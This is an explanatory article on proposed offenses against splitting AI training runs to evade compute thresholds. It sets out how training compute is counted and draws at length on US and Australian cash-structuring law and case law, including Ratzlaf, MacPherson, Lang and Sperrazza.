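# Anti-structuring offenses for AI training split to evade compute thresholds

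## Training compute, legal thresholds and what it means to split a training run

Some AI laws and draft treaties apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, such as 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer might try to avoid such a law by splitting the work into smaller pieces, which raises the question of whether doing so should be a crime. Banking law already prohibits a similar practice called structuring, which means splitting a transaction, such as a cash deposit, into smaller ones to evade a reporting duty. An anti-structuring offense for AI training would prohibit splitting a training run to evade a compute threshold.

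A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which a legal duty or ban applies. The EU AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order required reports above 10^26 until a later order revoked it in January 2025. Of the eight proposed international agreements that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, four set a threshold for an outright ban, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU and US rules both rely on figures reported by developers themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

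### Counting the computation

A large language model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights or parameters. During training, the computer runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next token (a fragment of a word) with the actual token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The product of training is the list of weights that results after trillions of tokens. Anyone who has the file of weights can copy it and load it onto other machines. A training run is easy to divide because training can continue from the saved weights.

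The computation used to train an AI model consists of multiplications and additions on numbers with a fractional part, called floating-point operations, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explain the usual way of estimating the total. Passing one token forward through the model costs about two operations for every parameter. Working backward through the model, to find out how each weight should change, costs about twice that. This makes six operations per parameter per token, so that

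C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, switch on only part of their network for any given token, and for them N counts only the active parameters.

The formula is crude but fairly accurate. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 percent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a count that includes the extra computation needed for long texts. It also matches an example from the European Commission's guidelines, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Developers can instead estimate compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the hours of use and the share of peak speed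 achieved. Across 23 pairs of estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A developer whose formula gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore exceed a 10^26 threshold by the other method without having split or hidden anything.

Now take a model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training text. Six times 5 × 10^11 times 4 × 10^13 is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, a fifth above a threshold of 10^26. Suppose that the developer trains on the first third of the text and saves the weights, loads them again for the second third, and then does the same for the last. Each stage takes 4 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than Llama 3.1 405B took in full, and no stage comes near the threshold. The total has not moved, because the tokens simply add up:

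6 × N × (D₁ + D₂ + D₃) = 1.2 × 10^26

If each stage resumes exactly where the last one stopped, the finished model is, for practical purposes, the same as one trained in an unbroken run.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, estimate that reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days takes around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 34 percent of peak speed. That looks high, because the peak speed that Erben and colleagues give for the same chip implies about 38,000 chips for 10^26 operations and about 45,000 for the 1.2 × 10^26 in the example. By either estimate, the people such an offense could reach are few, rich and well advised, unlike the ordinary bank customer depositing cash.

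### Why regulators count it

Legislators use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do, which nobody can measure before the model exists. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check the amount without reading anybody's code. Compute also tracks spending, so a threshold applies to the best-funded developers and not to university groups. Ansari argues that compute is easier to restrict than algorithms because large training runs need buildings full of scarce chips that draw a lot of power, and governments can find those buildings and restrict those chips.

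Training compute is a fairly good stand-in for general ability. Erben and colleagues reproduce a plot of 231 language models by the research group Epoch AI, in which models from larger training runs tend to predict the next token better. They say compute is an unreliable guide to performance on any single task.

The main objection is that training compute is becoming a less reliable indicator of capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. *Beyond Training* (2026) says that a model that uses more compute when answering might need only 10^24 FLOP of training for an ability that would otherwise take 10^26. A fixed threshold will therefore miss a growing number of capable models even if nobody splits a run, and an offense against splitting cannot solve this problem.

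Erben and colleagues also list resistance to circumvention among the advantages of training compute, because a developer who uses less of it gets a weaker model. This is true of a developer who actually uses less, but not of one who uses the full amount and records it as several smaller amounts. They also name splitting across cloud providers as a way for a sufficiently motivated developer to escape oversight. Splitting matters to the law because the compute figure a regulator sees no longer reflects the capability it was meant to indicate.

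### Ways of dividing the work

A law on the subject has to recognize four ways of dividing a training run.

- Successive stages, or staged training: the developer trains one model in several steps, each starting from the weights that the last step produced.
- Parallel sites, or distributed training: several data centers train copies of one model at the same time, each on its own share of the text, and exchange updates so that the copies remain a single model.
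- Separate cloud accounts: one developer rents the machines under several customer accounts, at one cloud provider or more, and each account shows only a part of the work.
- Separate companies: one company does part of the training and passes the weights to another, which continues. Whether the law adds their work together may depend on common control, the legal test for treating separate companies or accounts as one actor.

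Splitting a run into stages or across sites determines how the machines do the work, and splitting it among accounts or companies determines whose name the work is done in, so a single project can combine them. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) considers successive stages the simplest and most affordable form, since the technical work hardly changes. Parallel work between unconnected sites is harder. The experiments the paper cites used four servers with eight chips each, on models of up to a billion parameters, and the paper leaves open whether the methods would scale to the largest models.

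An offense is harder to draft for parallel training that no one is in charge of. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses "distributed" for training that one organization coordinates across distant sites, and "decentralised" for projects in which a community contributes machines with no central coordinator. A prosecutor would know whom to charge in a distributed run. A fully decentralized run, which according to the paper nobody had yet achieved, might have thousands of contributors and no one who decided how to divide the total compute.

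Heim and colleagues give a reason to think logistics alone will deter much of this. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold sits just above today's models, a developer of the next generation would have to spread the work over more than ten cloud providers to keep each share below it, and few companies in the world have that much capacity to rent out. This argument is sound for a model ten times over the threshold but has little force for one slightly over it, where the law is the only obstacle to splitting. The 1.2 × 10^26 run in the example needs to be split only in two for each piece to fall below 10^26. Successive stages can also run at the same provider, although Heim and colleagues note that a single provider is well placed to connect them.

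### Staying small, splitting and evading

People use "evading the threshold" for at least three different acts, and they deserve different treatment.

A developer may simply train a smaller model. The developer in the example could stop at 33 trillion tokens, or 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, solely to avoid the law. It would have split nothing and concealed nothing, and the larger model that the duties would have covered would never exist. A regulator might even welcome this outcome. Erben and colleagues expect thresholds to push developers toward methods that need less compute, but they worry that promising research that needs a lot of compute may suffer as a side effect.

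Another developer trains the full model and splits the work for practical reasons. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues reported that the largest training runs drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, and cited projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much power to one site. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Developers also have ordinary reasons to train in stages, since they often improve a model they have already released instead of starting again.

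A structuring offense would target developers who split a training run for an evasive purpose, meaning to avoid a legal duty. An example is a developer who wants the 1.2 × 10^26 model and cuts the run into three because a single run would trigger the law. Knowing that the duty will not apply is not enough to show evasive purpose. An engineer who spreads a run over three sites because electricity is limited may know that each site stays under some reporting level, but she did not split the run to avoid reporting.

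An anti-structuring offense has to require both splitting a training run and doing so to evade the threshold, though data center meters don't record purpose. If motive alone were enough, the offense would also punish developers who train modest models to stay under the threshold. Defining it by conduct alone would punish much of normal engineering, such as splitting a run because of a power shortage.

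A developer might train a model with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, sell it for six months, and then train it further with another 3 × 10^25 FLOP. This is a product update if the developer added the second stage because customers asked for something better. The same computation looks a lot like structuring if the developer planned the second stage from the start and delayed it only to keep the first release under the threshold.

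An aggregation rule avoids the question of purpose by adding linked parts together before comparing them with a threshold, whatever the reason for the split. Under such a rule, all the splitters in these examples owe the same duties, and nobody has to determine their intent. A criminal offense is justified only if it does something that aggregation cannot.

### How the term came over from finance

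In 2024, Heim and colleagues warned that AI developers could split up training runs much as bank customers break up a transaction so that their bank will not automatically report it to the regulator. They call this "structuring" and "structured training". Seferis and Fist, in a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, call it "compute structuring" and also liken it to splitting financial transactions. Fist is an author of both papers. Kryś and colleagues had also adopted the name by 2025, for the parallel version in particular.

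In this literature, compute structuring means splitting or modifying computing work to avoid regulation that depends on the work's size or type. Purpose is part of the definition, as it is in finance, but the word "modifying" makes the definition broader than the financial one. Seferis and Fist include disguising AI training as another kind of computing, whereas a depositor who splits his cash does not pretend it is something else. Such disguise is closer to a false statement than to structuring, so a legislature that copied this definition into a criminal statute would be merging two different wrongs.

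The comparison with banking also leaves out a difference in who has to report. In the banking case that Heim and colleagues describe, the bank makes the report. A customer who splits a deposit breaks no reporting duty of his own, so the law needs a separate offense to punish him. AI thresholds mostly apply to the developer directly. Where the law counts all the compute that went into a model, as the EU AI Act does with its "cumulative" amount, a developer who trains the 1.2 × 10^26 model in three stages and notifies no one has already broken the law, and the splitting only makes the breach harder to detect. The developer is more like the bank customer where a cloud provider has to report on its clients, or where a law counts each run, account or company separately.

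## The United States cash-structuring offense and Ratzlaf v. United States

Congress began requiring reports of large cash transactions in 1970, but it did not specifically prohibit bank customers from splitting their cash to avoid the reports until 1986, when it made doing so a crime. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a gambler's conviction because the trial judge had not required the jury to find that he knew splitting was illegal. Congress rewrote the law later that year. Anyone who drafts a similar offense for AI training also has to decide how much a person must know about the law before splitting becomes a crime.

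### The report and who files it

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 let the Secretary of the Treasury require reports of cash transactions. *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, the current rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a bank to report each deposit, withdrawal, exchange or other transfer of more than $10,000 in cash. *Filing of reports*, in the same code, gives the bank 15 days to file the form, called a currency transaction report (CTR). A deposit of exactly $10,000 needs no report. A wire transfer of any size is also exempt because no cash changes hands.

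A companion rule, *Aggregation*, stops the simplest kind of splitting. A bank must treat cash transactions at all its branches in the country as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that they total more than $10,000 paid in or paid out within one business day. The customer's purpose is irrelevant, so a shopkeeper who deposits $6,000 twice in one day triggers a report. But the rule combines only transactions made at the same bank on the same business day. Someone who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday triggers no report, and neither does someone who deposits $9,000 at each of two banks on the same day.

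The 1970 act let the Secretary of the Treasury require reports from the bank and "any other participant in the transaction," including the customer, but the Secretary required them only from the bank.

### The gap before 1986

That choice decided *United States v. Anzalone*, a case about a customer of the Haymarket Cooperative Bank in Boston. On November 13, 1980, Anzalone bought three checks there totaling a little over $25,000. By December 1 he had bought nine more, totaling $75,000. None of the twelve checks was for more than $10,000, and the bank reported none of the purchases. Prosecutors charged Anzalone but not the bank. Because there was no structuring offense, they relied on the reporting act and on general statutes against concealing facts from the government and causing someone else to commit an offense.

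The 1st Circuit (1985), the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, reversed his conviction. The judges found nothing in the act or the regulations that prohibited a customer from splitting cash or required him to tell the bank he had done so. They said that punishing him anyway would violate the constitutional requirement that criminal laws give fair warning. They wrote that if the government wanted customers to report structured transactions, it should "require so in plain language."

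One judge agreed with the result but had doubts about the first day's three checks. Anzalone had bought them from two branches of the same bank, so the bank arguably did have to report them, and he might have spread the purchases around in the hope that it wouldn't notice. The later checks, bought on separate days, never created a duty to report. The judge thought that hiding an existing duty is different from preventing one from arising, and he found it hard to accept that a customer should go to jail for buying one $8,500 check on Monday and another on Tuesday.

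In *United States v. Tobon-Builes* (1983), however, the 11th Circuit upheld the prosecution of a man who had bought about 21 cashier's checks totaling some $185,200, using several names, some of them false. Whether a customer had committed a crime depended partly on where he banked. A U.S. Department of Justice brief lists appeals courts on both sides, with the 1st, 7th, 8th and 9th Circuits among those that refused to punish customers.

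In the Money Laundering Control Act of October 1986, Congress made it a crime to evade the bank's report, though customers still did not have to file anything themselves. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, a page from its manual for prosecutors, the new offense was a response to drug traffickers who laundered cash in this way. The Senate Judiciary Committee named *Anzalone* among the decisions it wanted to undo. A legislature whose AI law requires only cloud providers to report could close the same gap by making evasion a crime, as Congress did, or by requiring clients to report as well.

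### What section 5324 prohibits

The offense is section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. Subsection (a), which covers dealings with banks and other financial institutions, prohibits each of the following acts if a person does it "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements.

- Cause a failure to report, under clause (1). An example would be a customer who deposits $15,000 and talks the teller out of filing the form.
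- Cause a false report, under clause (2). Here the bank files, but the report omits or misstates something material, perhaps because the customer gave a false name.
- Structure a transaction, or assist in structuring one, under clause (3). This is the clause for the customer who splits the cash and for anyone who helps.

Each clause also covers attempts. Clauses (1) and (2) concern reports that the bank must file. Clause (3) can apply even if no report was ever due, which is how Congress dealt with the Monday and Tuesday checks that troubled the judge in *Anzalone*.

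The statute leaves the definition of "structure" to the regulations. The FFIEC, a council of federal bank regulators, reproduces the definition in *Appendix G* of its manual for bank examiners. It covers cash transactions of any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, "in any manner," as long as the person acts to evade the report. The total does not have to pass $10,000 at any one bank on any one day, so the offense covers much that the aggregation rule misses. FinCEN's *Suspicious activity reporting structuring*, a ruling from the Treasury's financial crimes agency, gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on several different days to avoid a report. The customer is structuring even though the bank does not add those deposits together for a currency transaction report.

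In 1986 the Senate committee gave its own example, a banking counterpart to the training run cut into three. A person with $18,000 in cash would be liable if they bought two $9,000 cashier's checks, at two banks or on two days, to avoid triggering a report. Someone who bought the same two checks for any other reason would not be liable. Nor would someone who split $2,000 into four transactions of $500, because $2,000 would not have required a report.

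Section 5324 refers to the reporting requirements instead of setting its own dollar figure, so the offense changes whenever they do. *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (National Law Review, 2026) describes an order that requires check cashers, currency exchangers and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions from $1,000 up to $10,000 until March 2027. Section 5324 has also prohibited evading such orders since 2001, so a customer there who splits cash into $900 transactions to avoid a report can commit the offense. The general threshold may soon rise. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that his department was working on increases. Legislators would not need to amend an AI offense written this way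 each time a regulator revised the compute threshold.

Structuring cash can be an offense under section 5324(a) even if the money does not come from crime. A separate money-laundering statute, passed as part of the same 1986 act, deals with the proceeds of unlawful activity. Someone who structures a lawful inheritance commits the same offense as someone who structures the takings of a drug ring, though the drug dealer may face a longer sentence. The government did not claim that Ratzlaf's money was unlawful.

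### A debt of $160,000

On October 20, 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at the High Sierra Casino in Reno, Nevada. The casino gave him a week to pay. On the last day, he returned with $100,000 in cash and told the staff that he wanted no written report of the payment. An official explained that the casino had to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check, which a bank issues against its own funds, for the full amount without reporting it. The casino then lent him a limousine and sent an employee with him to find a bank.

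Ratzlaf soon learned that banks also had to report large cash transactions. He and his wife went from bank to bank around Stateline, Nevada, and South Lake Tahoe, California, buying cashier's checks for $9,500 each. At some banks they asked for two checks, one each, and canceled when the staff said the bank would have to report the purchase. Ratzlaf took $76,000 in checks back to the casino. A few weeks later he gave three other people cash to buy more checks for him, and he and his wife bought another five over a week.

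Prosecutors charged Ratzlaf with structuring. His wife and the casino employee who had escorted him were codefendants. The trial judge told the jury that the government had to prove that Ratzlaf knew about the banks' reporting duty and tried to evade it, but not that he knew structuring was illegal. The jury convicted him, the judge sentenced him to prison and a fine, and the 9th Circuit affirmed.

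Ratzlaf did not deny that he split the cash to avoid the banks' reports. His appeal depended on the meaning of "willfully." At the time, the criminal penalty for violating section 5324 was in section 5322, which set fines and up to five years in prison for anyone "willfully violating" a group of reporting provisions. Ratzlaf argued that nobody could willfully violate the structuring law without knowing that structuring was illegal. Ten federal appeals courts, including the 9th Circuit, had held that this knowledge was not required. Only the 1st Circuit had come close to his reading, but it also allowed convictions for reckless disregard of the law.

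### The majority

Five of the nine justices agreed with Ratzlaf. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for them and began with the statute's wording. Section 5324 already required a purpose of evading the report, so "willfully" in section 5322 would add nothing if it meant only that purpose. The government's lawyer had confirmed at oral argument that, on his reading, the offense would be the same without section 5322. Courts had also read "willfully" as requiring a purpose to disobey the law when they applied section 5322 to other reporting duties, and Ginsburg did not think the same word in the same sentence should change its meaning from one offense to another.

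The government replied that ordinary people don't structure transactions innocently, so a purpose of evading the report is wrongful enough by itself. Ginsburg answered that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious" and gave examples of people who would be felons under the government's reading. A small business owner might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week instead of making one larger weekly deposit, because she knows that the tax authorities can see the reports and wants to avoid an audit. Other people might keep their deposits small because they fear that a report will attract burglars, or because they want to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

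Ginsburg also gave examples of lawful splitting from tax law. In the 1870s the Supreme Court saw nothing illegal in a man paying a $20 debt with two $10 checks to avoid a two-cent stamp duty on checks of $20 or more. In the 1990s many Americans gave a relative $10,000 on December 31 and another $10,000 the next day, which kept each gift within that year's tax-free allowance. The business owner is a stronger example because Congress had prohibited structuring but neither of these practices. She does exactly what section 5324 describes, and the government conceded that it could prosecute her unless she had a special exemption.

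The majority accepted that ignorance of the law is generally no defense, but held that by using the word "willfully," Congress had made an exception for people who don't know that structuring is a crime. Ginsburg added that if the word had been ambiguous, the defendant would have had the benefit of the doubt. Because the holding rested on the statute and not the Constitution, Congress was free to remove the word.

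### Blackmun's dissent

Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justices Sandra Day O'Connor and Clarence Thomas, thought the jury had already found everything the law required. In criminal law, "willfully" usually means that a person knows what he is doing, whether or not he knows that it is a crime. Blackmun thought the word still had a purpose under this reading, even if it added nothing to section 5324, because section 5322 also applied to some reporting provisions that did not specify a state of mind.

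He also explained why earlier cases had left the issue unclear. Under the other provisions, the person who breaks the law is the one who has to report. A bank that knows it must file a report and fails to do so necessarily knows that it is breaking the law. But a customer who structures transactions may know about the bank's duty without knowing that the law restricts his own behavior.

An AI developer that knows it must notify a regulator and doesn't is in the same position as a bank that knowingly fails to report a cash transaction. The difficulty in *Ratzlaf* arises only when the developer has no duty to report and a separate provision prohibits splitting the training run.

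Blackmun was not troubled by the lack of notice because anyone guilty of structuring, by definition, knows that the government regulates large cash transactions and goes out of his way to deprive it of information. He also doubted that the statute covered the business owner, since a person with legitimate business reasons for frequent deposits is not evading anything. That is true, but it does not address Ginsburg's example, in which the owner split her deposits to keep the reports from the tax authorities.

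His argument about what Congress had intended was stronger. In the Senate committee's $18,000 example, the only state of mind that mattered was the intent to keep the banks from having to report. In 1991, a House committee had written about a parallel offense for cash crossing the border, saying that the government would not have to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Ginsburg dismissed the House report because it accompanied a bill that did not pass, and she declined to let legislative history override words she considered clear.

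The two sides also disagreed about the decision's practical effect. Blackmun predicted that it would make prosecution "difficult or impossible in most cases." Ginsburg thought that juries could infer knowledge of the law from a defendant's conduct, as they already did for other reporting offenses.

### Congress removes the word

After the decision, the U.S. Department of Justice had to drop many pending cases, because investigators who had finished their work under the old rule generally had no evidence that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. The decision also applied retroactively, and people already convicted began filing petitions in large numbers. These early setbacks seemed to support Blackmun, but they don't show how hard prosecution would have been in the long run, since investigators had had no reason to look for evidence of that knowledge. In 1995 the 9th Circuit upheld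 convictions from a trial in which the jury had been instructed on willfulness. Knowledge of illegality would be easier to prove against a large AI developer than against a gambler, because the developer employs lawyers whose job is to know which rules apply to its training runs. A "willfully" requirement would therefore probably hinder prosecutors less in these cases than it did in banking.

By March 21, 1994, ten weeks after the *Ratzlaf* decision, the House Banking Committee had added an amendment to a pending bill so that the government would not have to prove that a defendant knew structuring was illegal. A floor statement in the Congressional Record (1994) cited *Ratzlaf* as the reason and quoted Blackmun's dissent. The House approved the final version by 410 votes to 12, according to Voteview's *103rd Congress > House > Vote 965* (1994). That margin is weak evidence of members' views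 on structuring, since the bill also dealt with community development banks, small business loans and flood insurance. The bill became law on September 23 as the Riegle Community Development and Regulatory Improvement Act of 1994.

The amendment excluded section 5324 from section 5322's penalty for willful violations (U.S. Code, 2011, notes). It also gave section 5324 its own penalty, which applies to "whoever violates this section" and does not contain the word "willfully."

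That penalty is a fine, up to five years in prison, or both. The maximum prison term rises to ten years and the maximum fine doubles if the person was also violating another federal law or if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. The government can also seize the money through civil forfeiture, which had never required willfulness.

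### What prosecutors must prove today

For offenses since September 1994, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction* says that prosecutors need only prove that the defendant acted to evade the reporting requirements. In practice, they must also prove that he knew of the reporting duty, because nobody can try to evade a duty he has never heard of. The defendant must also have committed one of the acts that section 5324 prohibits, but he does not have to know that the act is a crime.

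Ratzlaf admitted to all of this, and under today's law the trial judge's instruction would be correct. Ginsburg's business owner could be convicted as well, because she wanted to evade the reports, even if her reason was to avoid an audit. The law is less clear for people with a more sympathetic reason for avoiding attention. In a 1992 forfeiture case, before the amendment, a man had split a large cash gift into several small deposits. The 3rd Circuit held that a jury could accept his explanation that he wanted to respect the donor's privacy and feared that burglars would target her, since she kept hundreds of thousands of dollars in her house. An AI developer might similarly argue that it split a training run to keep the size of its next model from competitors. But if it feared that they would learn the size from the regulator's report, that argument comes close to admitting an evasive purpose.

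The purpose requirement is therefore the main protection for innocent customers. Justice Department officials told the Senate in 1986 that it "shields innocent conduct from prosecution." A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every evening because she doesn't want cash on the premises overnight commits no offense, even if she knows that banks report larger sums. Her deposits may look the same as those of someone evading the reports, and prosecutors usually have to prove a customer's purpose from the pattern of transactions and whatever the customer said about them.

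## How courts infer an evasive purpose from a pattern of transactions

Juries in the United States have convicted people of structuring largely on the pattern of their transactions. Australian law also starts from the pattern, but if the pattern points to evasion, the defendant has to prove that he had another purpose. A prosecutor of an AI developer would also have to infer the developer's purpose, using training logs and cloud bills instead of deposit slips.

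### Thirty-two deposits on Staten Island

William MacPherson, a New York City police officer who also rented out property, deposited $258,100 in cash between September 26, 2000, and January 16, 2001. He made 32 deposits at three banks on Staten Island, none for more than $10,000. Twenty-three were between $9,000 and $9,200. On six days in October and November he deposited exactly $9,000 at each of the three banks, so he could bank $27,000 in a day without any bank having to report it.

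Prosecutors argued that MacPherson had been keeping the cash out of reach of a court judgment and now felt safe putting it back in the bank. They did not claim that the money came from crime. A person injured at one of his properties had sued him for $2.5 million in 1997, and he had no insurance against the claim. He sold five properties and withdrew $220,000 in cash while the case was pending. It settled for $27,000 in September 2000, the month the deposits began.

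The jury convicted MacPherson, but the trial judge set the verdict aside because he thought the evidence did not show that MacPherson knew about the banks' reports or meant to avoid them. In *United States of America v. William MacPherson* (2005), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, reinstated the verdict. It acknowledged that there was no direct evidence of his knowledge or intent, but held that a jury could infer both from the amounts he chose to deposit and his willingness to "sacrifice efficiency and convenience." He could have deposited the cash all at once, because it was not income that arrived week by week, which might have explained repeated deposits.

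The opinion records no innocent reason for the pattern. MacPherson argued instead that he knew only that banks filled out some kind of form, not that the government required it. A similar argument succeeded in the Sixth Circuit in 1993. When a customer named Baydoun brought $16,700 to a bank, the teller said she would have to fill out a "form" for a deposit over $10,000. He deposited $3,000 and brought in the rest in small amounts over the next two days. The Sixth Circuit found no evidence that he meant to deprive the government of anything.

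MacPherson had received more warning than that. Citibank had filed four reports on his large withdrawals in 1998 and 1999, three of them on one day. A bank manager testified that she always filled out the government's form in front of the customer. The judges found it very unlikely that MacPherson, a police officer, would go through these identity checks repeatedly without learning what they were for.

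MacPherson also argued that his money was lawful and that he had no reason to hide it once the lawsuit was over. The lawful source made no difference to the court. A jury may consider a lack of motive, but prosecutors do not have to prove motive, and the judges declined to guess at MacPherson's.

The appeals court decided only that a rational jury could convict on this evidence. It relied on its earlier decision in *United States v. Nersesian*, where the pattern was weaker. In one month, Nersesian and others had spent $117,000 in cash at banks around New York City on more than a hundred $1,000 money orders, each far below $10,000. The court conceded that the evidence was also consistent with a defendant who had never heard of the reports, but it upheld the conviction because choosing between the two explanations was the jury's job.

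### When a pattern is not enough

Bank examiners are more cautious than the judges in *Nersesian*. The FFIEC manual warns that a deposit of $9,900 on Monday and another on Wednesday do not by themselves establish structuring, and that the bank should look at the account's history and what it knows about the customer. An innocent business is far more likely to make two such deposits than six days of identical deposits at three different banks.

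Even a striking pattern of transactions may show little about the purpose of the person who carried it out. In the summer of 2013, Ashley Thomas flew to California twice and made 34 withdrawals from her checking accounts at 28 bank branches. The withdrawals totaled more than $200,000, and none exceeded $10,000. Leaders of a marijuana ring had paid for her travel. A jury convicted her of structuring, but the Ninth Circuit reversed the structuring convictions in 2018 in *United States of America v. Ashley Starling Thomas* (FindLaw). Other people had put the money into her accounts, and she withdrew roughly the same amounts within a day or two. The majority saw no evidence that she had chosen the amounts or knew why anyone else had chosen them.

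One judge dissented on this point. Thomas had opened two new accounts just before the first trip, spread her withdrawals across the state, and given false and inconsistent explanations to a bank teller and a tax investigator. These facts suggest that she was hiding something, but it may have been the source of the money rather than the size of the withdrawals. An engineer who runs three training jobs from a schedule someone else wrote may be in a similar position, and the schedule is better evidence against the person who wrote it.

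Prosecutors have an easier case when someone sees the defendant change his plans to avoid a report. FinCEN's *Judge Rules Defendant Guilty of Structuring; No Connection to Criminal Activity Alleged* describes the owner of a limousine business who made about 15 cash deposits in five months of 2007, nearly all for between $9,000 and $9,900. Once, he handed a teller two stacks of $10,000. When the teller began to prepare a report, the owner took $100 off each stack. A judge convicted him of structuring for that transaction and acquitted him on a second charge. The AI counterpart would be a developer that plans a single training run, learns that it has to notify a regulator, and splits the run into three.

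### What the defendant divided

Prosecutors also have to identify the larger amount that a defendant split. Prosecutors charged Jerry Lang with 85 crimes, one for each check he had cashed for less than $10,000. The jury convicted him on 70 of the charges, but the Eleventh Circuit, in *United States v. Jerry Dwayne Lang* (2013), vacated all 70 convictions and ordered the trial court to dismiss the indictment.

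A bank has no duty to report a single cash transaction below the threshold, so the court reasoned that nobody can evade a report by making one such transaction. The crime is dividing a larger amount, and none of the 85 charges mentioned a larger amount. On appeal, prosecutors said that Lang received 21 payments of more than $10,000 over eight months, had them split into smaller checks and cashed the checks separately. The indictment would probably have been valid if it had charged him with splitting those payments.

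Two other appeals courts had already counted structuring in this way. The Seventh Circuit counted one offense when a defendant divided $81,500 into ten deposits, and the Tenth Circuit counted one when a man made a $24,000 mortgage payment in three installments of $9,000, $9,000 and $6,000.

Two years after *Lang*, the same court heard the case of a defendant who had not started with a single large sum. Robert Sperrazza, an anesthesiologist in Georgia, cashed his patients' checks about every ten days. In 2008 he cashed checks on 36 days, and on 24 of them the total was between $9,000 and $10,000. He argued that prosecutors had to show he had more than $10,000 in hand and then divided it. The Eleventh Circuit rejected this argument in *United States v. Robert B. Sperrazza* (2015). It held that each charge must include at least two transactions that together exceed $10,000, but the defendant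 need not have had all the money at once. It gave the example of a person who holds $9,000 in checks, knows that more than $1,000 will arrive the next day, and cashes the first batch immediately to avoid a report.

The prosecutors made a different mistake by charging Sperrazza's 2007 and 2008 transactions as two offenses. They conceded that he had followed a single course of structuring and that the calendar year was no reason to split it in two.

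If prosecutors charged the developer that trained its 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP model in three stages, a charge that named only the second stage would fail for the same reason as the charges against Lang. They would have to identify the finished model and the training compute that went into it. Charging all three stages separately would also multiply the penalty for what may have been one decision.

The stages of a training run are easier to connect to each other than cash deposits are. Cash is interchangeable, so investigators need other facts to link one $9,000 deposit to the next. If an AI developer has kept its records, investigators can trace the saved weights from the finished model back to the first stage.

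It is harder to say when the larger whole came into existence. On the reasoning in *Lang* alone, the developer that stopped just under the threshold, sold its model for six months and then trained it further could argue that it never divided anything, because no one had decided on the larger run when the first part ended. Under *Sperrazza*, it might be enough that the developer expected to continue and stopped where it did to avoid the duty. Judge Robin Rosenbaum, dissenting in *Sperrazza*, would have required control of more than $10,000 at the time of the transactions. Her view has some force for AI training, since a developer may not know whether it will want or be able to afford a second stage until it sees how the first one performs.

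### Australia's offense

Australia has written more of this into its statute. Section 142 of the *Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act 2006* (Federal Register of Legislation, version of June 4, 2026) applies to a person who takes part in two or more transactions that are each too small to report, or who causes someone else to do so. As in *Lang*, a single small transaction is therefore never enough. Transactions of A$10,000 or more in physical currency must be reported, according to *Reporting structuring*, guidance last updated in October 2025 by AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency.

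The court considers how the person carried out the transactions and any explanation he gave. It then has to decide whether "it would be reasonable to conclude" that his "sole or dominant purpose" was to avoid a transaction that would have required a report. The statute lists five matters to consider:

- the value of each transaction
- their total value
- the period over which they took place
- the interval between any of them
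- the locations

The list is not exhaustive. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a fine of 300 penalty units (the unit in which Australian statutes set fines), or both. Section 143 applies the same test and penalties to people who split cash and other monetary instruments that they move into or out of the country.

AUSTRAC gives an example of how a bank might use facts that are not on the list. A customer named Cerise deposits A$4,000 and then A$7,000 in cash on the same day. The next day she buys a bank check with A$6,500 and deposits another A$9,000. The bank finds that her known income comes mainly from social security and reports that it suspects her of structuring. Two of her four transactions are well below the limit, but A$26,500 in two days is hard to reconcile with her income. The example shows when a bank should report a customer, but a court would need more evidence to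 convict her.

Under subsection 142(2), the defendant escapes liability by proving that avoiding a report was not his sole or dominant purpose. The statute calls this a legal burden. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Burden of Proof* (2019) distinguishes it from an evidential burden, which requires a defendant only to produce or point to some evidence, after which the prosecution has to disprove the claim. Under a legal burden, he has to show that his account is more likely than not to be true, so he loses on this point if the court finds it equally likely to be true or false.

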